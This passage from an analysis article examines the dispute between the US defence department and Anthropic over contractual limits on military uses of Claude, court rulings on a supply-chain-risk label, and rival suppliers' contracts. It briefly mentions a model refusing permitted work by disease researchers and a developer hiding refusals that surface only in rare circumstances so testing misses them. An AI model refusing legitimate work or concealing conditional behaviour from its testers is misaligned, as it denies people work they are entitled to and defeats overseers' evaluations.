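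The government has cut only some of its commercial ties with Anthropic. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are far broader than the two exceptions in the court record, and he did not explain the difference. Other agencies have meanwhile worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

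Anthropic had told the court it stood to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet the day before Michael's interview, it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small company that depended on defence contracts probably could not have afforded to refuse.

### A ban on paper, a refusal and an off switch

Much of the argument confuses three ways a supplier can limit a model. Anthropic's two exceptions were of one kind, contractual bans, which cannot by themselves prevent a use. Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude Gov to do, and Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company has no technical means to enforce. If an officer connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might learn of it from the press. It could then sue or stop supplying new models, but the weapon would already have been in use.

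A refusal trained into the model can block a request when it is made, without anyone at the company taking part. It is also cruder, because the user's purpose has to be inferred from the request. A request to rank the vehicles in a photograph by threat, for example, does not show whether an officer or a drone will act on the answer. The model may therefore help with forbidden uses, or refuse permitted ones, as happened to the disease researchers.

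Whether a supplier can switch off a model depends on where the model runs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer within minutes. Claude Gov runs on systems that Anthropic cannot reach, and a deployed model stays as it is until the department approves a replacement. Anthropic therefore could not have switched it off during the Iran war. It could only have declined to supply the next version, which would have left the department with an ageing but working model.

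The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

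Testing can settle part of the dispute. The department could give each new version the same 1,000 lawful military tasks and reject it if refusals rose from five to forty. But such a test could easily miss a refusal that a developer had hidden so that it appeared only in rare circumstances. The possibility of hidden refusals is the department's best technical argument, but it applies equally to a supplier that has signed an "any lawful use" clause.

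### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The excerpts it published allow the department to use the model for all lawful purposes, but bar it from having the model independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that later changes in the rules would not loosen the contract, that its models would run only in the cloud with its own safety software, and that staff with security clearances would stay involved.

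Under those terms, OpenAI made more written concessions than Anthropic but kept more technical control. If the department mainly feared that a supplier could shut off its AI, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. NSPM-11 has since barred suppliers from using such control without federal approval. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

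xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems in February, with no published exceptions. Google reportedly did so in April. Press accounts of its contract describe a statement that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but no right for Google to veto lawful operations. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia were among the companies in the agreements of 1 May, which the department said were for lawful operational use.

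None of these contracts is public in full, so outsiders cannot tell how much the remaining safeguards restrict military use. Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers' position and filed a brief in support of Anthropic in a personal capacity.

### What "lawful" leaves open

In February, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it wanted neither of the disputed uses. In a statement quoted by WFMD, he called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If both sides meant the same thing, a ban would have prevented little that the department wanted to do.

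"Human involvement" could mean that an officer approves each target, or only that she launches the drone. No American law or treaty requires an officer to approve each target. The law of war does not specify how many decisions a person must make in an attack, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where another rule already requires human control, so it has little effect.

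The directive is also department policy, which Hegseth can rewrite. If he abolished the senior review, a weapon that now needs three officials' approval could go into service without it, and a supplier that had accepted a plain "any lawful use" clause would already have agreed to that use. Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same until both sides changed it. The department's own lawyers would usually decide what is lawful, and a court would seldom hear of a disputed use.

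Amodei argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". American agencies have bought commercial records, such as the locations of mobile phones, without a warrant. If an analyst needed an hour to turn one person's purchased records into a profile, a million profiles would take 500 analysts a year, at 2,000 hours each. Software that needed one second per profile would finish in under twelve days. Every purchase might be as lawful as before, but analysts' time would no longer limit how many people an agency could profile.

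Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rests on reliability, so it would weaken as models improve. Its objection to surveillance would grow stronger, because a more capable model can build more profiles and infer more from each one.

### Who should set the limits

The department's best argument is about authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or refuse to fund it, but Amodei is unelected. If eight suppliers each wrote their own rules for military use, a commander whose software combined several models would have to know which rules applied at each step. Thayer (2026) concedes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it keeps control over lawful uses of a vital tool.

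For example, Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But a ship with 36 seconds to stop a missile has no time to call for an exception, even if it rarely needs one. The two sides could have solved this by exempting defences against incoming missiles in advance.

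Anthropic replies that it was describing its product. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in conducting operations. Similarly, an engine maker can refuse to approve its engine above a certain temperature without taking command of the air force. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which someone trying to hold it hostage would not do.

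The harder it is for the buyer to switch suppliers, the closer a supplier's limit comes to a veto. In February Claude was the only frontier model on the department's most highly classified networks, and replacing it would have taken months. Hegseth's complaint had some force then, but much less after 1 May, when the department had eight suppliers. If a military fears dependence on one company, buying from several is a better remedy than punishing its current supplier.

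The same competition makes supplier limits a weak check. If each of eight companies had an even chance of refusing a dangerous use, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would agree would be 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6 per cent. When another company agrees, a refusal prevents the use only if that company's model cannot do the job. The refusal may still delay the use, and it draws the department's attention to a weakness that its small testing staff might otherwise miss.

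The limits can therefore cover a gap in the law or in testing for a while, but they are a poor permanent arrangement because the company can drop them under commercial pressure, as Anthropic dropped most of its own during the talks. Congress could set limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that bind both the department and every supplier, and could change them openly as the evidence improves.

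The D.C. Circuit's decision may make even the stopgap less useful. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. In its rehearing petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". A supplier that doubts its model may therefore sign the clause without saying so and leave the department to discover the fault. A Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers could get some of these problems reported without giving any company a say over operations.
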